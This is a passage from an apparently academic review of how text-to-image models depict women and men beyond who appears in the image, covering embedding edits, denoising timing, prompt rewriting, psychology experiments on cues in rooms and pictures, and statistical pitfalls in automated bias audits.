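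A small gap between the text embeddings could still matter, because cosine similarity weights every direction equally, but the image network may respond strongly to some directions and not at all to others. The gap after denoising may also come mainly from the person in the image, since these models generate mostly men when the prompt contains the word "person".

To find out what the text embedding causes, researchers have to change it and look at the resulting image. The test with 1,000 seeds doesn't do this; it only repeats the comparison made after denoising. Because the embedding doesn't depend on the seed, the test adds just one more set of three prompts on the text side.

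### An assistant in a pink hat

*How Bias Binds* (Li, Chang and Chen, 2025) is a small-scale study of how a model combines the words of a prompt, for example when an object and its colour both describe the same person. In Stable Diffusion 1.5's text embeddings, "pink" was close to the average for images of women, while "hat" and "orange" were closer to the average for images of men.

They then added objects and colours to prompts about jobs and measured the split between men and women. Their score is 0 for an even split and rises as one gender dominates.

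| Job | Job alone | With an object or coloured object |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 0.26 | 0.35 |
| CEO | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| Mechanic | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| Nurse | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Secretary | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Average of all jobs tested | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Some of these combinations amplify bias, as Li and colleagues emphasise. In one comparison, a scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9. But the average in the table didn't change, and the splits for mechanics and nurses became much more even. Giving a secretary a briefcase also reduced the imbalance. A green hat raised the score for assistants but lowered it for farmers and guards, so an object's effect depends on the job.

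To see where the gender information sits, the researchers edited the embeddings of individual words. They removed the part of each word's embedding that points in the same direction as "woman":

*c*\* = *c* − (⟨*c*, *s*⟩ / ⟨*s*, *s*⟩) × *s*

In this formula, *c* is the word's embedding, *s* is the embedding of "woman", and the angle brackets mean multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding the results.

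In the prompt "a photo of an assistant wearing a pink hat", editing "assistant", "pink" or "hat" alone made little difference. Editing either the whole phrase "an assistant" or the whole phrase "a pink hat" gave the person male features. Editing both phrases at once produced a picture of a hat with nobody wearing it. The researchers suggest that information about a noun may leak to nearby words when the image network draws on the prompt, so editing the noun alone would not remove all of it.

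These example pictures don't show how often this happens, but they suggest that Wu and colleagues' advice to remove gender bias from text embeddings is hard to follow. Gender information seems to be spread over several words, and removing all of it can remove the person as well.

*How Bias Binds* mostly measures which gender appears with an object, but some of its images show how one detail can lead to others. Assistants in pink hats often appeared outdoors among fields and trees, perhaps because pink hats are rare in offices. Some of the people with briefcases also wore suits, which the prompts hadn't mentioned. A gender word could therefore change the background indirectly, by adding an object that usually appears in a particular setting. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that such indirect links may account for some of the bias that their straight-line fit doesn't explain, but they haven't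 tested this.

The person's job can also change to fit their gender. Chakraborty and colleagues describe a model that, when prompted for a man working as a hairdresser, placed him in a barbershop instead of a hairdressing salon. Neither "man" nor "hairdresser" would necessarily produce a barbershop on its own.

### How early the layout forms

At each denoising step, a diffusion model has an estimate of the finished picture. Chakraborty and colleagues decoded these estimates for same-seed pairs of images of men and women, and measured how much the two layouts differed. On three of the four models, about 80% of the final difference was present after 11 to 12% of the steps. For Stable Diffusion 2.0, that is 6 steps out of 50.

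One gender word can affect the entire picture partly because it already steers the model while the picture is little more than noise, before the person's position and background are settled. This agrees with Yamamoto and colleagues' work on Stable Diffusion 3.5, where layout and viewpoint were readable before clothing and hair.

The researchers then switched the gender word partway. One gender's prompt guided the early steps and the other's guided the rest.

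| Model | 80% of the layout difference in place | Gender recognisable in 90% of estimates | Gender word switched | Layout kept from the first gender | Images that show the second gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.0 | after 12% of steps | after 26% | after 20 of 50 steps | 81% | 71% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | after 11% | after 21% | after 10 of 28 | 77% | 81% |
| FLUX.1-dev | after 11% | after 11% | after 6 of 28 | 81% | 50% |
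| PixArt-Σ | after 25% | after 35% | after 8 of 20 | 57% | 100% |

Images from the first three models kept most of the first gender's layout and often still showed the first gender. On FLUX.1-dev, half the images did not show the requested gender, even though the prompt had specified it for almost 80% of the steps.

PixArt-Σ was the exception, as its layouts took longer to diverge and the switch changed the gender in every image. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute this to gender forming later in PixArt-Σ than in the other models, but the timings only partly support that explanation. The switch came after 40% of PixArt-Σ's steps, when gender was already recognisable in at least 90% of its estimates. A recognisable gender can therefore still change, and it seems to change more readily in PixArt-Σ than in FLUX.1-dev.

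The models also differ in how many steps they take and how much noise each step removes. A quarter of the way through PixArt-Σ's 20 steps isn't necessarily the same stage as a quarter of the way through another model's 50, and this may account for some of the difference in timing.

This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the prompt at a known step and observed the result. They also applied a correction to the early steps, and its effect fits the same account. The correction removed 60 to 73% of the gender gap in features that form early, but only 18 to 27% of the gap in features that form late.

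But the timing doesn't explain why the woman ends up posing. A diffusion model settles the layout early for any prompt, and changing "red" to "blue" might also make two layouts diverge in the first few steps. Chakraborty and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a word unrelated to gender. Their results show when the gender word affects the image, but the association between women and posing presumably comes from training.

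They did vary the guidance, a setting that controls how strongly the prompt steers each step. On FLUX.1-dev, doubling it from 2.5 to 5.0 widened the gap in pose and objects from 0.41 to 0.60 standard deviations. If this holds up, users who raise the guidance to match their prompt more closely also get more stereotyped images. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, doubling it from 3.0 to 6.0 widened the gap only from 0.51 to 0.57, an increase that could be noise.

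### When a language model rewrites the prompt

A language model that rewrites the prompt could also add gendered detail. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide states that a chat model such as GPT-5.5 revises the prompt automatically when it calls the image tool.

Urman and colleagues' study of countries provides the clearest evidence that prompt rewriting can add stereotypes. *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities* (2025) provides further evidence. The word "traditional" appeared in 23.2% of the rewritten prompts for images labelled "impractical", but in only 4.7% of those for the other images.

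The evidence for gender is mixed. In *From job titles to jawlines* (2025), GPT-4 wrote image prompts from anonymised academic CVs. The prompts usually used neutral words such as "individual" and "person", but DALL·E still drew a man. The prompts also often included glasses and a blazer or business suit, so the clothes and accessories came from the language model, while the gender came from the image model. An auditor who checked the prompts only for "he" and "she" would have found nothing wrong.

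Park, An and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Stereotypical?*, studied open generators that use a language model to interpret the prompt. These generators come with a system prompt, a fixed set of instructions for how the language model should read and elaborate on the user's request. Four such generators produced images with more lopsided demographics, on average, than four generators without a language model. The two groups also differ in training data and size, so this doesn't show that the language model is responsible.

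The researchers converted the language model's internal representation of neutral prompts back into words. The resulting text often contained gendered terms, but it contained fewer when they removed the system prompt. The demographic details in this text matched those in the image 64% of the time.

Without the rate expected by chance, the 64% agreement in gender between texts and images doesn't show that the text influences the image. If 75% of the texts and 75% of the images were male, with no connection between them, they would still agree 0.75² + 0.25² = 62.5% of the time.

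Removing the system prompt is a better test, and it barely changed the gender bias in the images. On a scale from 0 (an even gender split) to 1, bias fell from 0.925 to 0.917 on Qwen-Image and rose from 0.906 to 0.916 on SANA 1.5. On a second set of prompts, it fell by about 0.03 on both models. The system prompt therefore seems to account for very little of the gender imbalance, although Park and colleagues present it as an important way for bias to enter the images.

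Different instructions can have a larger effect. When the language model wrote new instructions for each prompt, with the aim of avoiding stereotypes, gender bias fell to 0.816 and 0.771. With a single fixed instruction to be fair, the overall bias score rose slightly on both models.

Park and colleagues measured the people in the images, not their surroundings. They found that naming one characteristic made others less varied. For instance, "a female civil engineer" often produced white women with blonde hair. Neither their results nor the CV experiment shows whether a language model gives female engineers different objects than male engineers.

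Auditors can test this on some commercial systems, because OpenAI returns the revised prompt with the picture. They could request pictures of a woman engineer and a man engineer a few hundred times each and count the tools, clothes and settings in the revised prompts. Giving both the original and revised prompts to an open model, as Urman and colleagues did for countries, would then show how much the rewriting changes the picture. It is too late to test some of the older findings this way, because DALL·E 3 stopped working on Microsoft's cloud service in March 2026, according to the company's *Prompt transformation* page.

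## Whether surroundings and objects affect viewers

Differences in how an image generator draws women and men matter most if they change what viewers believe or do. Psychologists have found that the objects in a room can change women's stated interest in a field, even when nobody is in the room. Other researchers have found that pictures of people can change beliefs about who does which job. None of these experiments changed only the setting, pose or objects around a person in a generated picture, so applying their findings to image generators takes some inference.

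### A minute with a Star Trek poster

In *Ambient Belonging* (2009), Cheryan, Plaut and colleagues furnished a small classroom in Stanford's computer science building in two ways. One version had objects that students associate with computer scientists, such as a Star Trek poster, video game boxes, soda cans and computer parts. The other had a nature poster, art, water bottles and general-interest magazines. Students who were not majoring in computer science came in one at a time. The experimenter told them to ignore the objects because another group was sharing the room, then left them there for about a minute. The students later answered questions about their interest in computer science.

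Women who had sat in the room with the nature poster were far more interested, by about 1.4 standard deviations based on the published means. Men's interest was slightly lower in that room, but the difference could be due to chance.

An effect of 1.4 standard deviations is very large for a few objects, and the sample was very small. Cheryan and colleagues recruited 52 students and excluded 13, mostly seniors and people who had not given their gender or year, which left 22 women and 17 men. With about 11 women per room, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 1.25 standard deviations or larger. Small studies that detect an effect therefore tend to overestimate it, and the true effect is probably well below 1.4.

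The women rated the two rooms as equally "geeky" (4.25 and 4.30 out of 7), while the men saw a clear difference. Cheryan and colleagues suspect that the women understood the word differently. The objects changed how much interest the women reported, but had no effect on scores on a computer science test or on a word-completion task meant to pick up thoughts about stereotypes and belonging.

The paper's other three experiments used written descriptions instead of a real room. In one, 34 women chose between two hypothetical all-female work teams that differed only in the objects in their offices. Participants rated the team with science-fiction items and computer parts as much more masculine (5.15 against 2.59 out of 7), and 82% chose the other team. Counting the men and women's faces on each team would not reveal this difference in perceived masculinity.

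### Photographs and web pages

Later experiments found smaller and more believable effects. In *Computing Whether She Belongs*, Master, Cheryan and Meltzoff (2016) showed 165 high-school students two photographs of the same classroom, decorated with similar sets of objects, only one of which was stereotypical. They told the students that the computer science courses in both rooms had the same homework, a male teacher and equal numbers of girls and boys. The room without the stereotypical objects was preferred by 68% of the girls and 48% of the boys. Girls' interest in taking the course was 0.89 points higher for that room on a seven-point scale, or a little over half a standard deviation. Boys' interest was the same for both rooms.

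This room experiment is the most similar to viewing a generated picture with no people in it. But each student saw both photographs, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for.

The experiments had conflicting results about which set of objects affects interest. The table gives average interest on seven-point scales. The questions varied between experiments, so the numbers can be compared only within a row.

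| Participants and material | Baseline | Stereotypical objects | Other objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, real room | 1.70 | 1.17 | 3.40 |
| Girls, photographs | 2.91 | 2.80 | 3.69 |
| Boys, photographs | 3.96 | 3.69 | 3.73 |
| Women, descriptions of web design companies | 4.97 | 3.26 | 5.37 |
| Men, descriptions of web design companies | 4.90 | 4.96 | 3.54 |

(The baseline for the real room comes from a separate group of students, whom the researchers surveyed several months later.)

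In the real room and the photographs, the stereotypical objects barely changed women's interest, and the other objects raised it. With the web design companies, the stereotypical objects put women off. Perhaps people who hear "computer science" already imagine the Star Trek poster. If so, a stereotyped picture does little further damage to a field that viewers already imagine that way, and more to a field they have no fixed image of. In the last row, the other objects put men off, so changing the surroundings can also have a drawback.

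In *Gender-Inclusive Design*, Metaxa-Kakavouli, Wang and colleagues (2018) recruited 111 young adults and showed each one of two web pages for an introductory computer science course. The pages had identical text and differed only in background image, colours and font. One had tree leaves on green, and the other had a Star Trek image and lime-green type on black. Of the women who saw the leaves, 80% said they would take the course, compared with 63% of those who saw Star Trek. Among the men, the figures were 88% and 78%.

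Both women and men responded less well to the Star Trek page. The drop was larger among women, but some groups had fewer than 30 people, so that difference could be due to chance. In the main test, women who saw the Star Trek page were 0.62 standard deviations less keen to enrol than all the other participants combined. This result is stronger, but the comparison mixes the effect of the design with any general difference between women and men.

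### How far to trust the room experiments

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of the real-room experiment, successful or failed. Researchers have run several variations on it, including a virtual classroom described in EdSurge's *No Need to Teach Girls Differently Online* (2014), but Cheryan took part in most of them.

Replication Index's *Hidden Figures* (2017) discusses failed replications of research on a related subject, stereotype threat, the idea that the fear of confirming a negative stereotype lowers people's performance. In *A Secondary Replication Attempt of Stereotype Susceptibility*, researchers reminded Asian women of identities associated with being good or bad at maths and found no effect on their maths scores. These studies measured performance, on which Cheryan and colleagues also found no effect. The failed replications therefore don't refute the result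 about interest, but they are a good reason to distrust results from a sample of 39.

The room experiments also measured what people said, which may differ from what they would do. *Psychologically Inclusive Design* (2019) tested behaviour in an online advertisement for a science and technology course, with a sample of 209,000. Adding a gender-inclusive photo and a statement of inclusion raised women's click rate by 26% and left men's unchanged. Similar changes to an enrolment page raised the number of women who signed up by up to 18%, according to Women in Academia Report's *Adding Inclusive Message to Marketing Materials Can Increase Women's Participation* (2019). These results are much better evidence that a page's appearance can affect choices, but they can't be credited to objects or settings because the photo showed women and came with a written message.

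*Causes and consequences of stereotypes* (Master, Alexander and colleagues, 2024) reports three preregistered experiments with 1,053 middle-school students, which found that a shortage of girls in a computer science class can itself suggest that girls aren't interested in the subject.

### Pictures of people

Guilbeault, Delecourt and colleagues (2024), in *Online images amplify gender bias*, asked a nationally representative US sample to search Google, and 423 people completed the task. One group searched for pictures of occupations, another searched for text about them, and a control group looked up unrelated things such as apples. The participants then rated which gender they associated with each occupation, from −1 (female) to 1 (male).

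Ratings in the picture group were only 0.06 further from neutral, on average, than in either of the other groups, but the difference was much larger for some occupations. The rating for "model" was −0.32 in the text group and −0.62 in the picture group. The picture group also showed more bias than the control group on a test of automatic associations, and still did three days later, but its difference from the text group wasn't statistically significant. Guilbeault and colleagues call this second result only suggestive.

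Their experiment compared pictures with text. The researchers recorded the gender of the main face in each picture, but the pictures also contained whatever clothes, tools and rooms were in Google's results. Some of the effect could come from those, and the experiment can't separate their influence from that of the face because it didn't compare different kinds of pictures.

*Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (2025) reports a related experiment with 459 people. Searching for pictures of occupations strengthened participants' biased beliefs about workers' age and gender, and affected their hiring preferences. This makes the age gap that Chakraborty and colleagues found in generated images more worrying.

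In one of the four survey experiments in *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024), participants saw AI-generated pictures of six accountants, mathematicians or tailors. The pictures showed either six men, generated by Stable Diffusion XL, or three men and three women, generated by a version the researchers had modified. Participants then estimated the share of men in that job in the United States. Compared with people who had seen no pictures, those who saw the all-male set gave higher estimates and those who saw the mixed set gave lower ones. Whether the researchers attributed the pictures to an AI or to an artist made no significant difference.

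Two of the other experiments varied something besides gender and race. In one, participants saw pictures of six Middle Eastern women, either all wearing head coverings or only three. Those who saw all six with head coverings gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern women cover their heads. The other experiment found the same effect for beards on Middle Eastern men. So how a generator depicts a group can change beliefs about that group, at least for a few minutes. Counting faces by gender and race would give both sets of women the same score.

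The procedure probably made the effect larger than it would be in ordinary life, because participants had to describe each woman's head covering before they gave their estimate. Someone scrolling past a picture might not notice the covering. The two sets of images came from different versions of the model, so the faces differed as well.

Experiments on generated people tend to leave out the surroundings, which is a sensible way to isolate the effect of faces. AlDahoul and colleagues requested close-up headshots in their prompts for jobs. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* used 100 Stable Diffusion headshots of financial managers, 85% of them white men, and tested participants with faces on a plain grey background.

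Smith and colleagues cite interviews and focus groups in which participants recognised stereotypes in facial expressions, signs of wealth and cultural details, as well as in who appeared, and described them as disparaging or socially harmful. A demeaning picture can be a harm in itself, even if it doesn't change anyone's beliefs.

### Dresses, kitchens and scale

One position is that many differences between generated men and women are harmless or accurate. Wu and colleagues' contrast between dresses and kitchens is an example. Women do wear dresses more often than men, so a generator that draws them that way misleads nobody. An audit that treated every detectable difference as a harm would report so many differences like this that more concerning ones, such as placing women in kitchens, would be hard to notice.

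Pictures and rooms may have little influence on careers. Stewart-Williams and Halsey attribute the gender gap in science and technology mainly to sex differences in career-related characteristics. El Hout, Garr Schultz and Cheryan (2021) reply that preferences can change and that the culture of some fields puts women off. The room experiments support the first of these points, because stated interest changed, but they don't show how much of the actual gender gap comes from objects such as posters.

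Surroundings can put people off even when they are accurate. The objects in Cheryan and colleagues' classroom weren't statements about women, true or false. If computer scientists really do own more Star Trek posters than other people, the room would be accurate and would still put off the same students.

The opposing view is that small cues add up when people produce pictures in huge numbers. Guilbeault and colleagues quote an 1861 lecture in which the abolitionist Frederick Douglass warned of the "silent influence" of cheap and universal pictures. AlDahoul and colleagues expect the effects they measured to grow as generated images spread.

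Even a very small average effect on viewers can matter if it is real, because many people see the picture. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a stereotyped picture on a course page cut the share of women viewers who enrol from 20% to 19%. Nobody would notice the change, but if 100,000 women viewed the page, 1,000 fewer would enrol.

The other version is that effects build up within one viewer over thousands of pictures. This also requires that the effects last and that each picture adds to the effect of those before it. Guilbeault and colleagues' three-day result is slight evidence that they last. The baselines in the room experiments suggest that they don't add up, since another stereotypical room had little effect on women who may already have had one in mind. The case for counting small cues is therefore stronger when it rests on many viewers than on one viewer's long exposure.

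It is also hard to tell whether some differences harm or help women. If a generator surrounds women engineers with plants and men engineers with machines, an auditor would reasonably call that a stereotype, and viewers might infer that women engineers do less engineering. Yet the room experiments imply that the picture with plants could interest more women in the field.

### The missing comparison

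To test depiction bias directly, researchers would have to keep the person the same and change their surroundings or activity. They could generate an image of a woman electrician and edit it so that she tightens a bolt in one version and poses in the other, then do the same with a man. Each viewer would see one of the four pictures and judge how skilled the person is, or whether to hire them. A second set could keep the pose the same and change only the background.

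The most interesting question is whether posing counts against the woman more than the man, and detecting such a difference takes a large sample. If the difference is 0.2 standard deviations, each picture needs roughly 800 viewers, or 3,200 in total. That is about seven times as many people as Guilbeault and colleagues recruited, but feasible online. An advertiser could run a version that measures real clicks by rotating generated pictures that differ only in the setting. Testing whether the effects build up would be harder, because researchers would have to control which pictures people see for weeks or months.

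## Finding and measuring bias nobody listed in advance

An auditor working from a fixed list of features can count only those features. Mannering used the object detector YOLOv3, whose standard version recognises 80 kinds of object, including ties and handbags but not aprons, hard hats or spanners. The results would therefore have been the same even if every woman had worn an apron. Since 2023, researchers have built tools that look for bias without a fixed list. Some use a language model to suggest possible biases, and others search for the prompts that produce the strongest bias.

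### Biases proposed by a language model

*OpenBias* (2024) starts from ordinary image captions. A language model reads each caption and suggests possible biases, each with a question and a set of answers. For "a person using a laptop", it might suggest the laptop's brand, the question "What brand is the laptop?" and a few brand names. After a filtering step, an image generator makes 10 pictures per caption, and LLaVA, a vision-language model, answers the question for each one. An entropy-based score indicates strong bias if most pictures get the same answer. The method found biases in laptop brands, train colours, horse breeds and people's attire. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) extended it to trace which words in a prompt influence a bias.

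Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, compare a prompt with altered versions of it. GPT-3 suggests which biases the prompt might trigger and writes the alternatives, such as "a male programmer" and "a female programmer". The generator makes 48 images for each prompt, a vision-language model answers questions about them, and software counts the words in the answers. The similarity of two sets of images is

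similarity = Σ min(*a*, *b*) / Σ max(*a*, *b*)

where *a* and *b* are the counts of one word in the two sets. Here are some invented counts:

| Word | Programmer | Male programmer | Female programmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 40 | 48 | 0 |
| Woman | 8 | 0 | 48 |
| Glasses | 30 | 32 | 12 |

The default programmer has a similarity of (40 + 0 + 30) / (48 + 8 + 32) = 0.80 to the male one and 20 / 118 = 0.17 to the female one. Much of that difference comes from the words "man" and "woman", which only repeat what a face count would show. For glasses alone, the similarities are 0.94 and 0.40. An auditor studying the rest of the picture should leave the gender words out.

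In both methods, a language model has to guess the biases before anyone looks at a picture. To test the guesses, Chinchure and colleagues showed people ten possible biases for each of 100 prompts and asked which ones might affect the images. People agreed with 90% of GPT-3's suggestions, but GPT-3 had suggested only 54% of the biases that people picked. For social biases such as gender the figure was 87%, so most of what it missed was of other kinds, such as objects and settings. People could choose only from the ten biases on the screen, so the test can't show what both they and GPT-3 overlooked. (POSE avoids this problem by taking its features from the images.)

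### Searching for prompts

*MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) also automates the choice of prompts, using a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps the best candidates and varies them. Llama 3.1, a language model, writes 15 short prompts, and the image generator makes 15 images from each. Llama also writes 15 variations of each prompt that spell out different interpretations, such as nurses of different genders in different places. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, then compares every variation with every image. A prompt scores as biased if several variations have no good match among the images, or several images have no good match among the variations. For the next round, the five most biased prompts each get two altered versions, and five new prompts are added.

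The search can find biases nobody has named because its score measures missing variety of any kind. For some of the prompts it found, FLUX.1 Schnell always put the dog on grass, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 always zoomed in on the violets. *OpenBias* can miss such biases. For the caption "The person is holding a hotdog with onions on it", its language model suggested checking the person's gender, age and activity, but the pictures didn't show a person, so those questions had no answer. Cohen and colleagues' method instead pointed to the location and the absence of children.

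Settings were the most common of the 15 categories of missing concepts on all four models. This suggests backgrounds deserve more attention than they get, though the result may partly reflect the variations Llama produced. If those mostly change the place, most of the missing concepts will be places.

The evidence that this score is better than the older one is thin. Across occupations, it had a rank correlation of 0.72 with real gender imbalance in the US workforce, compared with 0.64 for *OpenBias*. But Cohen and colleagues tried three image-matching networks and kept CLIP because it did best on this test, while the other two scored 0.63 and 0.62. A separate test with people is more convincing, since differences in the score had a correlation of 0.71 with participants' judgements of which set of images was less biased.

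Always showing dogs on grass is a bias unrelated to gender. To find gender gaps with the same method, an auditor could run it on "a man" and "a woman" versions of the same prompts and compare which concepts are missing from each.

The search in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* targets gender directly. A language model writes a prompt word by word, with instructions not to mention gender. Meanwhile, small classifiers read the generator's internal activity and estimate how likely the picture is to show a man. The search looks for the prompt with the highest value of

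log P(prompt) + λ × log P(man | prompt)

The first term keeps the wording natural, the second pushes it towards men, and λ sets the balance between them. The same search can push the wording towards women instead.

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. The search also worked on a version of the model that other researchers had retrained to reduce bias. Standard job prompts produced 49% men on that version, but the search found prompts that produced 76%. An audit that counts faces on standard prompts can therefore miss bias that appears when the prompts change slightly.

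The researchers filtered the "neutral" prompts to remove any that gave the gender away, but evidently missed some. One describes an engineer in "a red dress accessorized with a pearl", and another mentions a doctor's commitment to "her patient's well-being".

This search covers a wider range of prompts, but it still scores only the gender or race of the person and no other features of the image. It also needs access to the generator's internal activity, so it can't be used on most commercial systems.

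### Do people agree with the labels?

Software labels the images in all of these audits, so researchers compare its labels with people's, or with another program's:

| Audit | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *OpenBias* | LLaVA and FairFace, a face classifier | 92.8% agreement on gender, 72.3% on age, 55.9% on race |
| Choi and colleagues | GPT-4o and one researcher | 95.4% agreement |
| Kolli and colleagues | GPT-5-mini and three annotators | kappa of 0.822 |
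| Wu and colleagues | Object detector and people, on 346 nouns from prompts | people confirmed 227 of 235 detections |

The 95.4% figure comes from the first version of SODA in 2025 and covers 2,161 attribute values (the figure in the 2026 revision is 92.3%). The researcher judged whether GPT-4o's answers were appropriate instead of labelling the images independently. This probably made the figure higher, because a plausible answer is easy to accept.

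Kappa adjusts agreement for luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kolli and colleagues report an observed agreement of 0.826 and a kappa of 0.822, which implies that chance agreement was only about 2%. That makes sense if they pooled the answers to all 23 questions, with dozens of different labels, but adjusting for chance then barely changed the score. On a single yes-or-no question with 50% chance agreement, the same observed agreement would give a kappa of 0.65. The three annotators had a kappa of 0.912 with each other, so the software was clearly less reliable than a person.

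Wu and colleagues' detector also failed to report 111 nouns. Some were too abstract to see in a picture, but people could see others. It missed "woman" most often, ten times.

### Labelling models with stereotypes of their own

A labeller can agree with people most of the time and still invent a gender gap. Suppose that half of the male engineers and half of the female engineers in a set of images hold a tool, but the labeller expects tools on men:

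| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Images that show a tool | 50% | 50% |
| Share of those tools that the labeller reports | 95% | 80% |
| Images without a tool where it reports one anyway | 10% | 2% |
| Images that the labeller marks as showing a tool | 52.5% | 41% |

The labeller classifies 91% of the images correctly overall, but its errors produce a false gap of 11.5 percentage points, which is at least as large as many of the real gaps in this field.

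A labeller's stereotype about the job can instead make a gap look smaller. Suppose 80% of the men and 20% of the women in images of engineers hold a tool, but the labeller associates engineers with tools and wrongly reports one in half of the images without one. It would report tools for 90% of the men and 60% of the women, reducing the measured gap from 60 percentage points to 30.

This worry is realistic, since Choi and colleagues cite two benchmarks, VisoGender and GenderBias-VL, on which vision-language models showed demographic bias. Kolli and colleagues acknowledge that their labeller's associations with occupations may shape its reports, but argue that its agreement with people makes this an unlikely explanation for their results. Overall agreement can't rule that explanation out, as the example shows.

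Chinchure and colleagues tested how labelling errors affect their scores by adding errors to 18% of the answers, the rate they had estimated for their labeller. The similarity scores changed by 4.7% and the bias scores by 13.1%. But they added the errors at random, and random errors mostly cancel out over many images. The test therefore shows little about stereotyped errors, which matter most here because they all shift the scores in the same direction.

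Choi and colleagues compared error rates between groups and found rates of 1.8 to 2.1%, but their sample contained only 43 clear errors. If they spread the sample evenly over the nine prompts for each product, each prompt accounts for about five errors, too few to rule out a moderate difference between groups. Stereotyping by the labeller is less of a risk with SODA's images, because most of them contain no person.

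The most relevant check on pictures of people is in POSE, where a second labelling model agreed on the direction of the main gaps but not on their size. Two models can share a stereotype, though, so a more direct test would be to edit a picture of a man holding a spanner to show a woman instead, leave the spanner and its position unchanged, and see whether the labeller still labels the spanner.

### Planting a bias and looking for it

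Nobody knows the full list of biases in real images, so it is hard to tell how many a tool has missed. Researchers can address this by adding biases deliberately. In *Quantifying Bias in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2023) tested their general bias measures on four generators and on deliberately biased versions.

Cai, Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDebias*, trained 17 models to add a particular detail whenever two trigger words appeared together. For example, "president" and "writing" produced a bald man with a red tie. The method from *OpenBias* detected the planted biases with only 31.1% accuracy, because details such as hairstyles fell outside the categories its language model had suggested. The *AutoDebias* detector, a vision-language model that analyzes the images first, reached 91.6%.

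Looking at the pictures first is probably better, but the 91.6% doesn't apply to ordinary gender bias. A planted detail appears in nearly every picture, and the detector reports a feature only if it occurs at least 60 percentage points more often than expected. That threshold would miss POSE's gap of 6 to 19 points in performing a task.

### 500 objects and 25 false alarms

Testing a longer list of objects turns up more real differences and more false ones. If an auditor tests 500 objects at the 5% level and gender affects none of them, about 25 (500 × 0.05) will still look significant.

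The Benjamini–Hochberg correction deals with this by making the threshold depend on how many objects have small p-values. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *k* for which

*p* at rank *k* ≤ (*k* / *m*) × 0.05

and reports the objects from rank 1 to rank *k*. With 500 objects, the threshold is 0.0001 for the first, 0.0002 for the second, and so on. In this invented example, gender really affects four objects:

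| Rank | Object | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Family | 0.000001 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Salad | 0.00004 | 0.0002 |
| 3 | Tie | 0.00032 | 0.0003 |
| 4 | Apron | 0.00035 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | Lamp | 0.0021 | 0.0005 |
| 6 | Mug | 0.0040 | 0.0006 |

All the later p-values are above their thresholds too, so the largest rank that passes is 4, and the auditor reports four objects. The tie is just above its own threshold but stays on the list because the apron, ranked below it, passes. Without the correction, the auditor would report about 29 objects, 25 of them flukes. A stricter rule that required a p-value of at most 0.0001 for every object would exclude the tie and the apron.

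The correction keeps the average share of false alarms among the reported objects at or below 5%. This holds if the tests are independent or have common kinds of positive dependence, such as when plates and glasses tend to appear together. The correction does not fix p-values that were already wrong, such as those from Wu and colleagues' chi-square tests.

Large numbers of tests can mislead in the other direction when researchers treat a non-significant result as evidence of stability. Kolli and colleagues report that 93.3% of combinations of job and label stayed the same when they reworded the prompts, meaning that p was above 0.05. But the average label appeared in only 1.2% of the images, and a change in something that rare is hard to detect. Camera labels appeared in 23.5% of images on average, and only 64.9% of their combinations stayed the same by this standard. Camera framing may be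 more sensitive to wording, as the researchers believe, but changes in it were also easier to detect because the labels were far more common.

### Twenty images and a score above zero

Entropy and divergence scores have a related problem, because small samples push them up. Imagine that a generator draws laptops in several equally common colours and that the buyer's gender makes no difference. The true Jensen–Shannon divergence between laptops for men and for women is then zero. In practice, one set of 20 might contain four red laptops and the other none, and the formula counts every such accident as a difference. These are the approximate average scores from chance alone:

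| Number of colours | 20 images per prompt | 200 images per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.007 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

With 20 images, a score of 0.20 could therefore mean moderate bias in an attribute with two values, or no bias in one with ten.

A permutation test estimates how much divergence chance alone would produce in a given set of images. In SODA, Choi and colleagues pooled the 20 images from the base prompt with the 20 for a group, shuffled them, split them into two random sets of 20 and calculated the divergence again. They did this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of random splits with a divergence at least as high as that of the original split.

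The 2025 results show why divergence scores need a significance test, since ranking by divergence alone can put the weaker evidence first. GPT Image-1's backpacks for young adults had a divergence of 0.175, but with a p-value of 0.23, meaning nearly a quarter of the random splits scored at least as high. Imagen 4's laptops for young adults had a lower divergence, 0.166, that was significant at the 1% level, probably because the laptops were more uniform, which leaves less room for chance differences.

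The number of shuffles limits how small a p-value can be. With 1,000 shuffles, the smallest is about 0.001, which is ten times the first threshold in the example with 500 objects. At least ten objects would have to reach that minimum before the Benjamini–Hochberg correction reported any of them, so an audit of that size needs tens of thousands of shuffles. For same-seed pairs, the auditor should randomly swap the "man" and "woman" labels within each pair, because shuffling labels across all the images would lose the benefit of the shared seed.

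Concentration scores, which are high when images look alike, are particularly risky with neutral prompts. Suppose a generator draws 90 male and 10 female engineers, whose shirts come in ten equally common colours regardless of gender. The true concentration is zero for both groups, but the measured concentration would average about 0.02 for the men and 0.23 for the women. The women would seem more stereotyped just because there are fewer of them. Comparing equal numbers of men and women would remove this difference.

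### Fixed lists and open vocabularies

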